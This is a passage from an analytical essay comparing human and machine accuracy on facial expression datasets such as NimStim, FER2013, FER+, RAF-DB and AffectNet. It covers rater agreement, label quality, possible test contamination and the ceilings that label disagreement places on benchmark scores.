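The published figures do not include how often two different raters agreed, but we can estimate it at about 73 per cent from the average share of raters who chose each label and how much that share varied between photographs. A program that always named the pose would match a randomly chosen rater 81 per cent of the time, more often than a second rater would, which is an example of the inequality from the previous section. Raters matched their own earlier answers 84 per cent of the time. The gap between 73 and 84 per cent suggests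 that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people rather than from carelessness, although some raters may have remembered their first answers.

### Poor acting and selected photographs

Some of the actors' attempts were much more convincing than others. On average, 76 per cent of viewers recognised closed-mouthed disgust, but the standard deviation between photographs was 23 points, compared with 2 points for open-mouthed happiness. The same people viewed all of these photographs, so most of the variation in recognition of disgust must come from the faces.

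During the break, the New York volunteers also saw each actor's calm and neutral faces side by side and had to say which was which. Actor 43 had the worst results. Only 18 per cent of people labelled this actor's calm face correctly and 12 per cent the neutral one, with a kappa of −0.65. Most viewers had evidently swapped the two labels, so they largely agreed with each other even though nearly all of them were scored as wrong.

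Tottenham and colleagues acknowledge that telling actors whether to open or close their mouths also made some expressions harder to recognise. Actors had to pose fear with the mouth closed, which few of them could do convincingly, and sadness with it open. The researchers later removed the photographs of the actor with the lowest average kappa.

A Swedish team got higher scores after choosing its photographs more carefully. For *The Umeå University Database of Facial Expressions*, Samuelsson, Jarnvik and colleagues (2012) took over 8,000 pictures of 60 amateur models and kept roughly the best one for each model and expression. They then asked 526 volunteers to rate each face on seven emotion scales, and counted an answer as correct if the intended emotion got the highest score. On average, 88 per cent of answers were correct. Fear was again the hardest emotion to recognise, at 73 per cent,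 and was again often mistaken for surprise. Scores still varied widely between photographs of the same emotion, with only 25 per cent of viewers correct on one sad face and 98 per cent on another.

Researchers often use only some of the NimStim photographs. *Emotional Context Influences Micro-Expression Recognition* tested 210 of them on thirty people and kept 120, requiring average accuracy above 85 per cent. *The Influence of Facial Signals on the Automatic Imitation of Hand Actions* excluded African-American and Asian-American actors, then used the twelve remaining actors whose happy, angry and neutral faces people had recognised best. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* used ten actors whose fearful faces people recognised with an average accuracy of 84 per cent, well above the full set's figure for either mouth position. Such selection suits experiments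 that need clear stimuli, but it raises the human score, so a program tested on all 672 photographs should not be compared with people who saw only the most easily recognised ones.

A shorter list of answers can also produce a high score. In *Positive and negative facial valence perception are modulated differently by eccentricity*, Akselevich and Gilaie-Dotan (2024) showed people happy, neutral and fearful NimStim faces for a fifth of a second and asked only whether each was positive, neutral or negative. People were right 91.5 per cent of the time when the face appeared in the centre of their vision. They couldn't call a fearful face surprised, which is the most common mistake on the full set.

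### Three language models on all 672 photographs

In 2025, *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three general-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Each model gave one answer for each of the 672 photographs, and the posed expression counted as the correct answer. *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, a summary by the international digital mental health network eMHIC, lists each model's accuracy and kappa. The intervals below are approximate, calculated from those figures and the number of photographs.

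| Model | Correct | 95% interval | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 83–89% | 0.83 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Experimental | 84% | 81–87% | 0.81 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 71–77% | 0.70 | 0.66–0.74 |

These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they treat the photographs as independent when each actor appears in up to sixteen of them.

The study concluded that GPT-4o and Gemini had reached human performance overall. It also reported that both models outperformed people on surprise, and that GPT-4o did so on calm or neutral faces as well.

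All three models were worst at recognising fear. According to eMHIC, they labelled between 36 and 52 per cent of fearful faces as surprised, while Tottenham's raters did so for 29 per cent of fearful faces with closed mouths and 19 per cent of those with open mouths. Even at 36 per cent, this confusion would account for over a quarter of GPT-4o's errors. It also makes the models' success on surprise less impressive, since a model that overuses the label "surprise" will also label more of the surprised faces correctly.

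Accuracy did not differ significantly by the actors' sex or race. However, the set included only six Asian-American and two Latino-American actors, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Other vision-language models have done much worse on similar photographs. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on posed faces from Warsaw and Amsterdam. The best, trained specifically on faces, got 75 per cent right on the Warsaw set and 78 per cent on the Amsterdam set, and the worst got 38 and 37. On the Warsaw set, four of the five never identified fear correctly.

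Newer and larger models have not clearly settled the question. The industry site AIMultiple showed 70 labelled face photographs five times each to twelve vision-language models, including several released in 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash came first with 67 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 63. As a group, the models recognised only 22 per cent of the angry faces. The photographs differ from those used to test GPT-4o, so these scores don't show that models have become worse since then. With 70 images, a score of 67 per cent is uncertain by about 11 points either way, and repeating the images does little to reduce that. On mostly unposed pictures, *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found four general-purpose models that got more than 60 per cent right overall.

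### Did the models match people?

Tottenham's 81 raters are the natural human reference for the 2025 test because they labelled the same 672 photographs. They averaged 81 per cent accuracy. GPT-4o scored about five points higher, Gemini about three points higher and Claude seven points lower. Accuracy is a better basis for this comparison than kappa, because the human kappa of 0.79 is an average of separate kappas for each photograph, whereas a model that gives one answer per photograph can only have a kappa for the whole set.

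People could answer "none of the above", which always counted as wrong. If the models had to choose one of the eight expressions, their task was slightly easier. The difference can't have mattered much, because people chose "none of the above" only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Even if they had identified the posed expression in all those cases, their average would have risen to no more than 83 per cent.

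Accepting "calm" for neutral faces and "neutral" for calm ones matters more. When the New York volunteers had to tell the two apart, they got 72 per cent of the neutral faces and 56 per cent of the calm ones right, compared with 79 to 91 per cent under the lenient rule. A model scored strictly would look worse than people scored leniently, even if it gave the same answers. In the 2025 results, calm and neutral are one category, which avoids this problem.

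The 81 per cent is also the score of an average rater working alone. Tottenham and colleagues report how accuracy varied between photographs and between actors, but not between raters, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o beat 55 per cent of the raters or 95 per cent. A group vote would very probably do better than the average rater. Even for closed-mouthed fear, more than half of the photographs were labelled correctly by at least half of the raters, and a vote would get those photographs right.

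GPT-4o and Gemini identified the expressions actors were trying to show in clear studio photographs as well as an average untrained American did. The human raters were mostly young, and most of the expressions were strong. The result does not extend to fear, where the models made the usual human mistake more often than people did.

### Could the models have seen the photographs before?

Models learn from enormous collections of web pages, and a test loses much of its value if those pages include the answers. In describing a study that used portraits by Velázquez, the Spanish university UFV warned that the training data of language models may include classic tests of social understanding.

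Access to NimStim is partly restricted. Columbia University asks people who want the photographs to email details of their laboratory and show that its head is affiliated with a research institution, according to *The NimStim Set of Facial Expressions*. But hundreds of laboratories could have copies by now, and some of the faces appear in published articles. Akselevich and Gilaie-Dotan's article, for example, which is free to read online, prints sample faces next to the words "fearful", "neutral" and "happy". The file names also identify the expressions. In 28m_fe_o, "fe" stands for fear and "o" for an open mouth.

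The models' mistakes are evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised the file names would not label more than a third of the fearful faces as surprised. Partial exposure is harder to rule out, because a model might have learned the labels for a few dozen of the faces and inferred the rest.

The terms of use would allow a better test of prior exposure. Tottenham and colleagues let scientific journals print photographs of only certain actors and forbid anyone to publish the others in any form. A researcher could compare a model's accuracy on the two groups, after allowing for how well people recognise each. Clearly higher accuracy on the printable actors would suggest that the model had seen their photographs before.

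Part of the training data is known for some older programs. FaceReader is commercial software that Noldus, a Dutch company, sells to researchers, and its developer has confirmed that the training set included the Karolinska photographs. Lewinski (2015), in *Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral*, tested the program on all 70 neutral faces from the Karolinska set and on 30 from the Warsaw set, which was not used for training. FaceReader did significantly better than people on both sets, and Lewinski concluded that training on the pictures did not matter. However, the published test statistics imply an advantage of about 1.9 standard deviations on the Karolinska faces and about 1.2 on the Warsaw faces. Training on the Karolinska faces could account for some of that gap, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

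Salas-Cáceres and colleagues found a much larger drop with version 10 of the program. It got 96 and 99 per cent right on the Warsaw and Amsterdam photographs, for which its makers publish accuracy figures. It got 37 and 15 per cent right on two sets of video clips of actors speaking, neither of which was in its training data. The missing training data can't be the whole reason for the drop, since speech moves the mouth and the other programs also did worse on the clips. The 15 per cent is also below chance, so a fault in the video processing seems likely.

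### Why people called neutral faces emotional

Lewinski reported as the main result that FaceReader recognised 90 per cent of the 100 neutral faces and people only 59 per cent, but these figures measure different things. The human figure is the average share of viewers who chose "neutral" in the original tests of the two sets. FaceReader gives every face a neutral score between 0 and 1, and 0.90 is the average of those scores, not the share of faces it labelled correctly. A program that gave every face a neutral score of 0.90 would have labelled all 100 correctly. Lewinski had worked for the company that develops FaceReader.

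The 59 per cent figure is low and still needs explaining. A trained coder checked the photographs for muscle movements that belong to a basic emotion and found none of any significance, so the actors probably weren't showing emotions by accident.

Part of the explanation is that many of the "wrong" answers may not have been emotions. Viewers of the Karolinska faces could answer "indistinct", and viewers of the Warsaw faces could choose "acceptance", "anticipation" or "other emotion". Lewinski counted all of these as failures to recognise a neutral face, although calling a neutral face indistinct is different from mistaking it for an angry one.

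Results from other sets also suggest that the task matters a lot. Lewinski cites 67 per cent for neutral faces in the Amsterdam set, and the *Toronto Ethnically Diverse face database* reports 68. But in the Umeå study, where people could rate a face on several emotions at once, neutral was rated highest 91 per cent of the time. NimStim's closed-mouthed neutral faces also reached 91 per cent when "calm" was accepted as an answer, and only about 7 per cent of answers named an emotion. If people were generally unable to see a neutral face as neutral, that should have shown up there too.

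When people see emotion in a neutral face, the shape of the face is a plausible cause. Some mouths turn down at rest, and heavy eyebrows can look like a frown. *What Facial Appearance Reveals Over Time* starts from the idea that signs of ageing can resemble expressions in the same way. When NimStim actors opened their mouths but kept a neutral expression, the share of answers naming an emotion rose from about 7 to 16 per cent, and most of the increase was in answers of surprise and fear.

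Lewinski suggests that people expect a slight smile in ordinary company and so read its absence as displeasure. He also points out that viewers judged the neutral faces among many emotional ones, which could have led them to look for emotion in every face. Both ideas are reasonable, but he did not test either.

FaceReader's advantage persists in a fairer comparison. In *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021) collected new answers from 101 people on images that included 1,246 posed photographs from four sets, among them the two Lewinski used. They gave the same photographs to FaceReader and two other commercial programs, Microsoft's Azure and Megvii's Face++. All three programs separated neutral faces from emotional ones better than people did.

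This study also included emotional faces, so it could measure how often programs called those neutral. Azure recognised every neutral face, but 37 per cent of the faces it called neutral were showing an emotion, as were 30 per cent for Face++. Lewinski's test could not measure this error because all 100 of its photographs were neutral. FaceReader recognised 99 per cent of the neutral faces, and only 8 per cent of the faces it called neutral were showing an emotion, though the test again included the Karolinska photographs from its training data.

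## The FER2013 web images and their relabelling as FER+

The labels of FER2013, whose photographs FER+ reuses, came mostly from the keywords used to find the pictures online. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville built the set. They combined 184 emotion keywords, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity to make nearly 600 search phrases, and kept the first 1,000 pictures Google returned for each. Software located the faces. Human labellers then rejected mislabelled pictures, corrected the cropping and removed some duplicates, and the team shrank the faces to grey images of 48 by 48 pixels. Mehdi Mirza and Ian Goodfellow picked a subset of 35,887 images and sorted the keywords into seven categories, the six basic emotions and neutral.

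A FER2013 label is therefore a search term that a labeller accepted. People accept a suggested label more readily than they would choose it themselves. Someone who sees a startled face from a search for "fear" may accept that label, even though they would have written "surprise" if the image had come without one.

The team made the set for a contest at a machine learning workshop in 2013. Contestants trained their programs on 28,709 labelled images. The other images formed two test sets of 3,589 each, a public one for the running leaderboard and a private one for choosing the winner.

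### Where the human score of 65 per cent comes from

The human score usually given for FER2013, 65 ± 5 per cent, comes from what Goodfellow and colleagues call "some small-scale experiments" by Goodfellow. For comparison, Goodfellow also collected 1,500 pictures of members of the laboratory acting out the seven expressions, and people got 68 ± 5 per cent of those right. The contest report does not give the number of people or the number of images they judged, or explain the ± 5.

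If each judgment concerned a different, randomly chosen face, the number of images can be roughly estimated from the margin. If the ± 5 is a 95 per cent interval, the number is 0.65 × 0.35 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)², or about 350. If it is a standard error, the number is 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.05², or about 90. The ± 5 could also be the spread between people, which would be little help in estimating the number of images. One judgment on each of the 1,500 acted pictures would have given a 95 per cent margin of only 2.4 points, so either people saw a fraction of those pictures or the margin measures something else.

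Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the two scores that label errors in FER2013 "do not make the task significantly harder, at least not for a human". They reasoned that the acted pictures have no label errors, since each label is what the actor was trying to show, and people did hardly better on them. But if both margins are 95 per cent intervals, the margin on the difference is about 7 points. Label errors could be lowering people's scores by 10 points and the experiment could still have produced these numbers. Bad acting also lowers the score on the acted pictures, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge, so that score is a poor measure of how well people do when the labels are correct.

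The organisers did not present 65 per cent as a ceiling. The winning program, by Yichuan Tang, had scored 71.2 per cent, and the organisers wrote that it was unclear whether the best network had reached the lowest possible error rate.

### How the figure changed in citation

Later papers often give the human score as 65.5 per cent. Pramerdorfer and Kampel (2016), in *Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks*, put human accuracy at "around 65.5%" and cite the contest report. Khaireddin and Chen (2021), in *Facial Emotion Recognition*, use the same number and note that most published methods beat it.

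The contest report gives 65.5 per cent as the score of a group of neural networks, a few sentences after the human figure, so somebody probably copied the wrong number. Bergstra and Cox (2013), in *Hyperparameter Optimization and Boosting for Classifying Facial Expressions*, built these networks as a baseline with as little learning as possible. The filters, which pick out patterns in the image, were random or nearly random. Only the last step, which weighs the patterns and chooses an emotion, learned from labelled faces. In each of four rounds, a computer tried 1,000 configurations and added the best to the group. The first network scored about 60 per cent, and all four together scored 65.5.

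The half-point makes no practical difference, but other changes affect what the number means. Barsoum and colleagues cite 65 ± 5 per cent as the accuracy of crowd-sourced labels. Goodfellow had measured how often people matched the FER2013 labels, which did not come from a crowd, so the figure does not measure how often those labels, or a crowd's, are right. Khaireddin and Chen also mention a forum discussion that put human accuracy on FER2013 at 65 to 68 per cent. That range seems to combine the two scores from 2013, although the 68 is for the acted pictures.

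Albanie and Vedaldi (2016), in *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV*, attribute the 68 per cent to "expert annotators". El Cheikh, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions*, write that the two creators of FER2013 did all the labelling themselves. In the contest report, Goodfellow and colleagues refer only to "human labelers", without mentioning experts or saying how many labelers there were.

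### A second measurement of people

Albanie and Vedaldi measured human accuracy again and described their method more fully. They drew 500 random faces from the public test set and split them into five groups, each with its own pool of annotators, most of whom were not computer vision experts. Every face received at least four answers. To keep people motivated, they ran the task as a competition to guess the official label, with a leaderboard and a constantly updated accuracy score. They found that this improved the answers significantly.

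Even so, the average annotator matched the FER2013 label on only 58.2 per cent of faces, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points between annotators. If accuracy follows a bell curve, about one annotator in five reached 65 per cent. Some of this variation is chance, because the score of a person who judges 100 faces will vary by about 5 points from one batch to another. Chance may also explain part of the gap between the 58 per cent average and the earlier experiment's 65 per cent, given how little we know about that experiment.

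Albanie and Vedaldi also tested people on two other sets. SFEW consists of film stills that its makers found by searching subtitles for emotion words and then checked by hand. FaceValue, their own set, consists of short clips from the British game show *Deal or No Deal*. Contestants open boxes to find out which prizes they have not won, and a low amount is good news because it raises the average of the remaining prizes. The correct label is whether the news was good or bad, which annotators had to guess from the contestant's face in the few seconds after the box was opened.

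| | FER2013 | SFEW | FaceValue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items people judged | 500 faces | 383 faces | 250 clips |
| Possible answers | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Average annotator accuracy | 58.2% | 53.0% | 62.0% |
| Spread between annotators | 8.0 points | 9.4 points | 8.1 points |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.574 | 0.424 | 0.491 |
| Pairwise agreement implied by kappa | about 65% | about 52% | about 75% or more |
| Best single network | 72.1% | 54.8% | – |

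The pairwise agreement figures are estimates. Those for the first two sets assume that people used each label about as often as it occurs in the set. The FaceValue figure is a minimum, based on the fact that chance agreement is at least 50 per cent when there are two possible answers.

On FER2013, two people agree on about 65 per cent of faces, but a person agrees with the official label on only 58 per cent. If the official label were one more viewer's opinion, the two figures would be about the same, as they are for SFEW. So the FER2013 labels seem to differ systematically from what viewers see, contrary to the conclusion from 2013 that label errors hardly matter. The difference is larger in FaceValue because the reference answer there comes from what happened to the contestant rather than from how the face looks, and a contestant may react to bad luck with an ironic smile that everyone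 reads as happy.

### What a program learns from 28,709 labels

Machines passed the human figures at once, with the top four contestants in 2013 scoring between 67.5 and 71.2 per cent. In 2016 Albanie and Vedaldi reached 72.9 per cent on the private test set with a single network, and Pramerdorfer and Kampel reached 75.2 per cent with a group of networks. *ResEmoteNet* (Roy, Kathania and colleagues, 2024) reports 79.8 per cent, three points above the best earlier result it lists, and *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) still cites that score as the highest. Ordinary programs remain well below it. For example, a compact network in *Facial Emotion Recognition on FER-2013 using an EfficientNetB2-Based Approach* (2026) got 68.8 per cent.

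Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, list no score above 74.1 per cent on the standard split, which is lower than the 2016 result. They warn that the scores in their review come from different experimental conditions and do not form a ranking. One program in their table scored 80.7 per cent, but its makers used their own division of the images into training and test sets.

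These programs had an advantage over the people because they learned from 28,709 faces with FER2013's own labels before the test, while the annotators relied on what they already knew about faces. A program can learn which faces a search for fear tends to bring up, how often each label occurs, and which mistakes the labellers tended to miss. None of this helps anyone read a face outside FER2013. Albanie and Vedaldi's annotators got a little of the same training, because their score updated after every answer and showed them whether they were right, but they saw hundreds of faces at most.

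Bergstra and Cox's random-filter networks matched the human score of 65 per cent on FER2013 by learning almost entirely from its labels. Bergstra and Cox designed the method before the set came out, and the filters contained almost no information about faces. The system used about 20,700 labelled examples to train the last step and another 8,000 to choose between configurations. It is unlikely to read expressions as well as a person does, and its score more likely owes a lot to having learned how the set was labelled.

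SFEW provides far less training data than FER2013, with fewer than a thousand labelled faces. Albanie and Vedaldi pretrained networks to recognise identities, then trained them on SFEW alone. These networks scored between 38 and 47 per cent on the faces that people had judged, while the annotators averaged 53 per cent. When the networks were trained on FER2013 first, the best one scored 54.8 per cent, less than two points above people. On FER2013, the same kind of network was 14 points above people. SFEW differs in other ways, and film stills may be harder for networks for reasons unrelated to labels, but we would expect this pattern if much of the networks' lead over people comes from training on a dataset's own labels.

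Adding training images labelled by other people can even lower a score. Pramerdorfer and Kampel rebuilt a network that Mollahosseini and colleagues had trained on seven expression datasets combined, and it did better on the FER2013 test when trained on FER2013 alone. Extra faces should generally help a program read expressions, so the other datasets probably apply the labels differently. Pramerdorfer and Kampel also report that extra data helped another team, which had allowed for the differences between datasets.

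### Ten new labels for every face

When Barsoum and colleagues relabelled the photographs for FER+, they first tried to save money by collecting answers for each face only until two crowd workers agreed on an emotion, but the labels were not good enough. They then collected ten answers per face and checked the workers with test questions that had known answers. Workers could choose one of the eight emotions, "unknown" or "not a face".

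To show that ten answers per image were worth paying for, the FER+ team took 10,000 of the images, treated the majority label of all ten workers as correct, and checked how often smaller groups reproduced it. Groups of three did so 46 per cent of the time, groups of five about 67 per cent, and groups of seven more than 80 per cent. The team concluded that the number of workers strongly affects label quality.

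The conclusion is reasonable, but this is weak evidence for it, because the smaller groups are drawn from the same ten workers whose votes set the "correct" answer. The majority among seven of them will nearly always match the majority among all ten, and a group of all ten would match it every time, even if everyone were guessing. The curve therefore measures how stable the label is as votes are added. It cannot show that the final label is right or that ten votes are enough.

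The figure of 46 per cent is also strangely low. A vote among three people should match the final label at least about as often as one person does, so a figure of 46 per cent would mean that single workers disagree with their group's majority more than half the time. The three figures fit a stricter rule much better. If each worker gives the majority label 77 per cent of the time, all three workers do so in 46 per cent of cases, at least four out of five in 67 per cent, and at least five out of seven in 80 per cent. Under the same assumption, a simple vote among three would give the majority label at least 87 per cent of the time.

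Barsoum and colleagues do not describe such a rule, and the calculation assumes that all faces are equally hard, which is certainly wrong. If the calculation is roughly right, 77 per cent is a human reference for FER+. That figure slightly overstates human performance, because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority.

### Four ways to train on divided votes

Because each face had ten votes, Barsoum and colleagues could compare ways of training a network on faces that people disagreed about. They trained the same kind of network under four schemes, five times each, and tested every trained network against the majority label.

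The first scheme uses just the majority label, so the network learns only that face 34791 shows fear. The second, the 30 per cent rule mentioned earlier, trains the network towards whichever acceptable emotion it already rates most likely. The third draws one vote at random each time the face is used in training, so over many passes "fear" comes up a little more often than "surprise". The fourth trains the network to reproduce all the vote shares at once. The team also discarded stray votes before training. The paper describes these as labels chosen "less than once", which would remove nothing, so it presumably means labels with a single vote, such as happiness for this face.

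| Training scheme | Average accuracy over five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 83.9% | 0.6 |
| Any label above 30 per cent | 84.0% | 0.4 |
| One vote drawn at random | 85.0% | 0.4 |
| All vote shares | 84.7% | 0.2 |

Networks trained on the divided votes predicted the majority label about one percentage point better than networks trained on the majority label alone, possibly because a five-to-four split between fear and surprise marks a face as ambiguous, while the majority label presents it as a clear case of fear. The difference is larger than the variation between runs but amounts to fewer than 40 test faces. Barsoum and colleagues had expected the second scheme to do better than it did, and suggest that it suffers because it accepts several answers in training while the test accepts only one.

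### Why scores are higher on FER+

In 2016, single networks of similar design scored 72.7 per cent on FER2013, in Pramerdorfer and Kampel's tests, and about 85 per cent on FER+. Both tests used the same photographs, except that the FER+ test left some out. *SRE-FER* (2026) explains that researchers normally drop an image if its most common label is "unknown" or "not a face".

Barsoum and colleagues do not say how many test images they kept, but the percentages in their table of errors fit whole numbers of faces if the test had about 3,336 images. That means they dropped about 250 of the original 3,589, or 7 per cent. If the FER2013 network had got all of these wrong, leaving them out would raise its score from 72.7 to 78.2 per cent. Of the rise of about 12 points, dropping images therefore explains at most 5.5, and the new labels explain the rest. The effect of dropping images is probably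 smaller than 5.5 points, because the network must have got some of them right.

But the new labels are also easier to predict, because they changed how common each emotion is. The table below compares the two sets of labels, using FER+ counts from El Cheikh and colleagues, and gives the accuracy of Barsoum and colleagues' best network.

| Label | Faces in FER2013 | Faces in FER+ after filtering | Network accuracy on FER+ |
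|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6,198 (17%) | 10,996 (35%) | 90% |
| Happiness | 8,989 (25%) | 9,039 (29%) | 94% |
| Surprise | 4,002 (11%) | 3,941 (13%) | 87% |
| Sadness | 6,077 (17%) | 3,751 (12%) | 68% |
| Anger | 4,953 (14%) | 2,656 (8%) | 82% |
| Fear | 5,121 (14%) | 682 (2%) | 52% |
| Disgust | 547 (1.5%) | 158 (0.5%) | 26% |
| Contempt | – | 150 (0.5%) | 4% |

The fear label almost disappeared when people chose the labels themselves, and at least 4,798 faces previously labelled with an emotion were relabelled neutral. Neutral and happy faces, which the network recognises best, grew from 42 to 64 per cent of the set. If the FER+ test had the same mixture of emotions as FER2013, and the network's accuracy on each emotion stayed the same, its overall score would fall from 85.4 to about 80 per cent. The change in mixture would therefore account for nearly half of the rise in the score.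 Ten people's judgements are still better evidence of how a face looks than a search word is.

The rare emotions barely affect overall accuracy. The best network recognised one of the 24 contemptuous faces in the FER+ test and five of the 19 disgusted ones. El Cheikh and colleagues later trained three programs on FER+. The programs got between 81 and 87 per cent of all faces right, but scored between 52 and 65 per cent when each of the eight emotions had equal weight.

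The best FER+ score that Georgiou and colleagues list is 91.6 per cent, from 2023, and HyperAI's leaderboard *Facial Expression Recognition On Fer 1* lists the program PAtt-Lite at 95.6 per cent. Both are far above the rough human reference of 77 per cent, but the programs have again trained on the set's own labels, and the test images are not always the same. El Cheikh and colleagues dropped 12.6 per cent of the whole set, and *STAR-FER* (2026) uses a "cleaned" test of 3,136 images without contempt, 200 fewer than in 2016. If a program scored 91.6 per cent on the 2016 test and got 40 per cent of the 200 missing faces wrong, dropping them would raise its score by two points.

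### A score that the labels make implausible

The old and new label counts can also help in judging very high scores on FER2013. The number of faces that kept a given label cannot exceed the smaller of that label's two counts in the table. These smaller counts add up to 26,375, so at most 84 per cent of the faces that remained after filtering kept their old label. A program that gave every face its FER+ majority label would score at most 86 per cent on FER2013, even if it also matched the old label on every dropped image. To score higher, a program has to predict where the old labels differ from what most people see.

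Roy, Kathania and Sharma (2024) followed their ResEmoteNet paper with *Improvement in Facial Emotion Recognition using Synthetic Data Generated by Diffusion Model*, which reported a score of 96.5 per cent on FER2013. They added computer-generated faces to the training set until every emotion had 15,000 examples, and left the test set unchanged. Without the generated faces, the score was 79.8 per cent.

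Generated faces could well help a program to recognise rare expressions, but they can't explain how a program learned to reproduce labels that most viewers would reject. The prompts used to generate them, such as "A face of a woman in her 30's expressing disgust emotion", contain no information about the search results of 2013 or the mistakes that labellers let through. Information about the test images may have reached the program during training, or the scoring may contain a mistake. Roy and colleagues have published code for the network, which could help someone check for either problem.

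The earlier 79.8 per cent is within the limit. Roy and colleagues list 416 disgusted faces in that test, which is impossible because FER2013 has only 111 outside the training set. The seven counts fit the real test set if they are matched to different emotions, so this looks like a labelling error in the table that would not affect the overall score.

### Forty labels per face in RAF-DB

RAF-DB, another set of web photographs, has about four times as many labels per face as FER+. According to *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (2026), RAF-DB's makers collected 29,672 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr using English emotion words. Around 40 annotators labelled each image, and the makers then reconciled their answers (*Faces or Models?*, 2026).

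Forty votes make the majority label much more reliable than ten do. In the earlier example of a face that 60 per cent of possible annotators call fearful, the majority label is "fear" about 98 per cent of the time with forty votes, compared with 84 per cent with ten. A researcher who has the individual votes could also estimate how divided people are on each face with about half the error.

Most researchers, however, use only the 15,339 images labelled with a single basic emotion, about half of the set. Another 3,954 have compound labels, and *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) lists eleven such labels, including "fearful surprise". Face 34791 would probably have received that label in RAF-DB, and the usual test would have left it out. The RAF-DB test therefore contains fewer of the faces that people disagree about,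 which should raise both people's and programs' scores. It is also uneven, with 1,185 happy faces and only 74 fearful ones among its 3,068 images.

The highest RAF-DB score in Georgiou and colleagues' review is 92.6 per cent, shared by two programs. The review also reports that one of them, S2D, scored 92.2 per cent on RAF-DB after training on that set and 76.2 per cent after training on AffectNet instead. Both sets contain colour photographs from the web and use the same seven emotions, but the pictures differ in other ways, so labelling habits cannot explain all of the 16-point gap. The 76 per cent score is the fairer one to compare with a person's because, like the AffectNet-trained program, a person labelling RAF-DB faces has not studied 12,271 of its labels beforehand.

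## AffectNet and its 60.7 per cent agreement between two annotators

AffectNet has many more labelled images than RAF-DB but far fewer labels per image. Only 36,000 of its roughly 450,000 labelled images have labels from two annotators, who agreed on 60.7 per cent of them. Georgiou and colleagues compare that figure with the best programs' scores, just over 68 per cent, and suggest that the labels may be limiting the scores.

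Mollahosseini and colleagues avoided crowd workers, whose labels vary in quality. They gave each annotator a tutorial and three training sessions with 200 practice images, then reviewed the answers with them. People without this training would probably have agreed less often.

### Agreement by category

The AffectNet paper shows how often the second annotator gave the same label as the first, for each label. The last column below is calculated from the same figures but excludes images the second annotator labelled "none", "uncertain" or "non-face".

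| One annotator's label | Second annotator agrees | Most common other answer | Agreement within the eight expression labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 80% | Neutral, 6% | 86% |
| Sad | 70% | Neutral, 12% | 75% |
| Disgust | 68% | Anger, 13% | 73% |
| Contempt | 67% | Neutral, 10% | 71% |
| Surprise | 67% | Fear, 14% | 73% |
| Anger | 62% | Neutral, 8% | 70% |
| Fear | 61% | Surprise, 15% | 65% |
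| Neutral | 51% | None, 11% | 62% |
| Non-face | 84% | Happy, 4% | – |
| Uncertain | 21% | Neutral, 14% | – |
| None | 10% | Neutral, 23% | – |

Annotators rarely agreed that a face showed an emotion outside the list. When one answered "none", the other was more likely to answer neutral, angry, sad or happy than "none". Mollahosseini and colleagues looked at some of these faces and thought the expressions were very subtle.

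If both annotators used the eleven labels at the rates found in the whole set, they would agree 19 per cent of the time by chance, well below the observed 60.7 per cent. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.52.

### A range for the best possible score

If the annotators are interchangeable, the best accuracy a machine can reach against one annotator's label lies between 60.7 per cent and its square root, 77.9 per cent, by the inequality explained earlier. The exact figure depends on how the disagreement is spread over the images.

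Suppose everyone agrees on 21.4 per cent of the images and splits evenly between two labels on the rest. Two people then agree on 0.214 + 0.786 × 0.5 = 60.7 per cent, and no program can do better than that. Now suppose that every image is split between two labels in the same ratio, with a share p choosing the more common one. Then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.607

which gives p = 0.73. A program that always gives the more common label would match one annotator 73 per cent of the time. The top of the range requires one favourite label per image, with the other votes scattered as widely as possible. With eleven labels, the highest value that this can produce is 77.6 per cent.

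The annotators were probably not quite interchangeable. The second annotator chose "contempt" for 3 per cent of the images the first had labelled "happy", and "happy" for 7.5 per cent of those the first had labelled "contempt". Because there were far more happy labels than contempt labels, the first combination was about five times as common, using the label counts in Fard, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), *AffectNet+*. Interchangeable annotators would have produced the two combinations about equally often, so some annotators evidently used "contempt" much more freely than others. The lower end of the range still holds, but the upper end might not.

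The lower end has a different weakness, which is that the annotators could see some of the face's surroundings, while programs usually get only the cropped face. The annotators' software marked the face with a green box inside the picture. If two annotators both call a face happy because they can see a birthday cake, their agreement depends on information that the program lacks.

### Why 60.7 per cent does not fit the usual test

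The 60.7 per cent agreement comes from a sample that includes drawings, watermarked pictures and faces that the annotators could not classify. Tests of recognition programs leave these images out, which greatly affects the comparison with human agreement.

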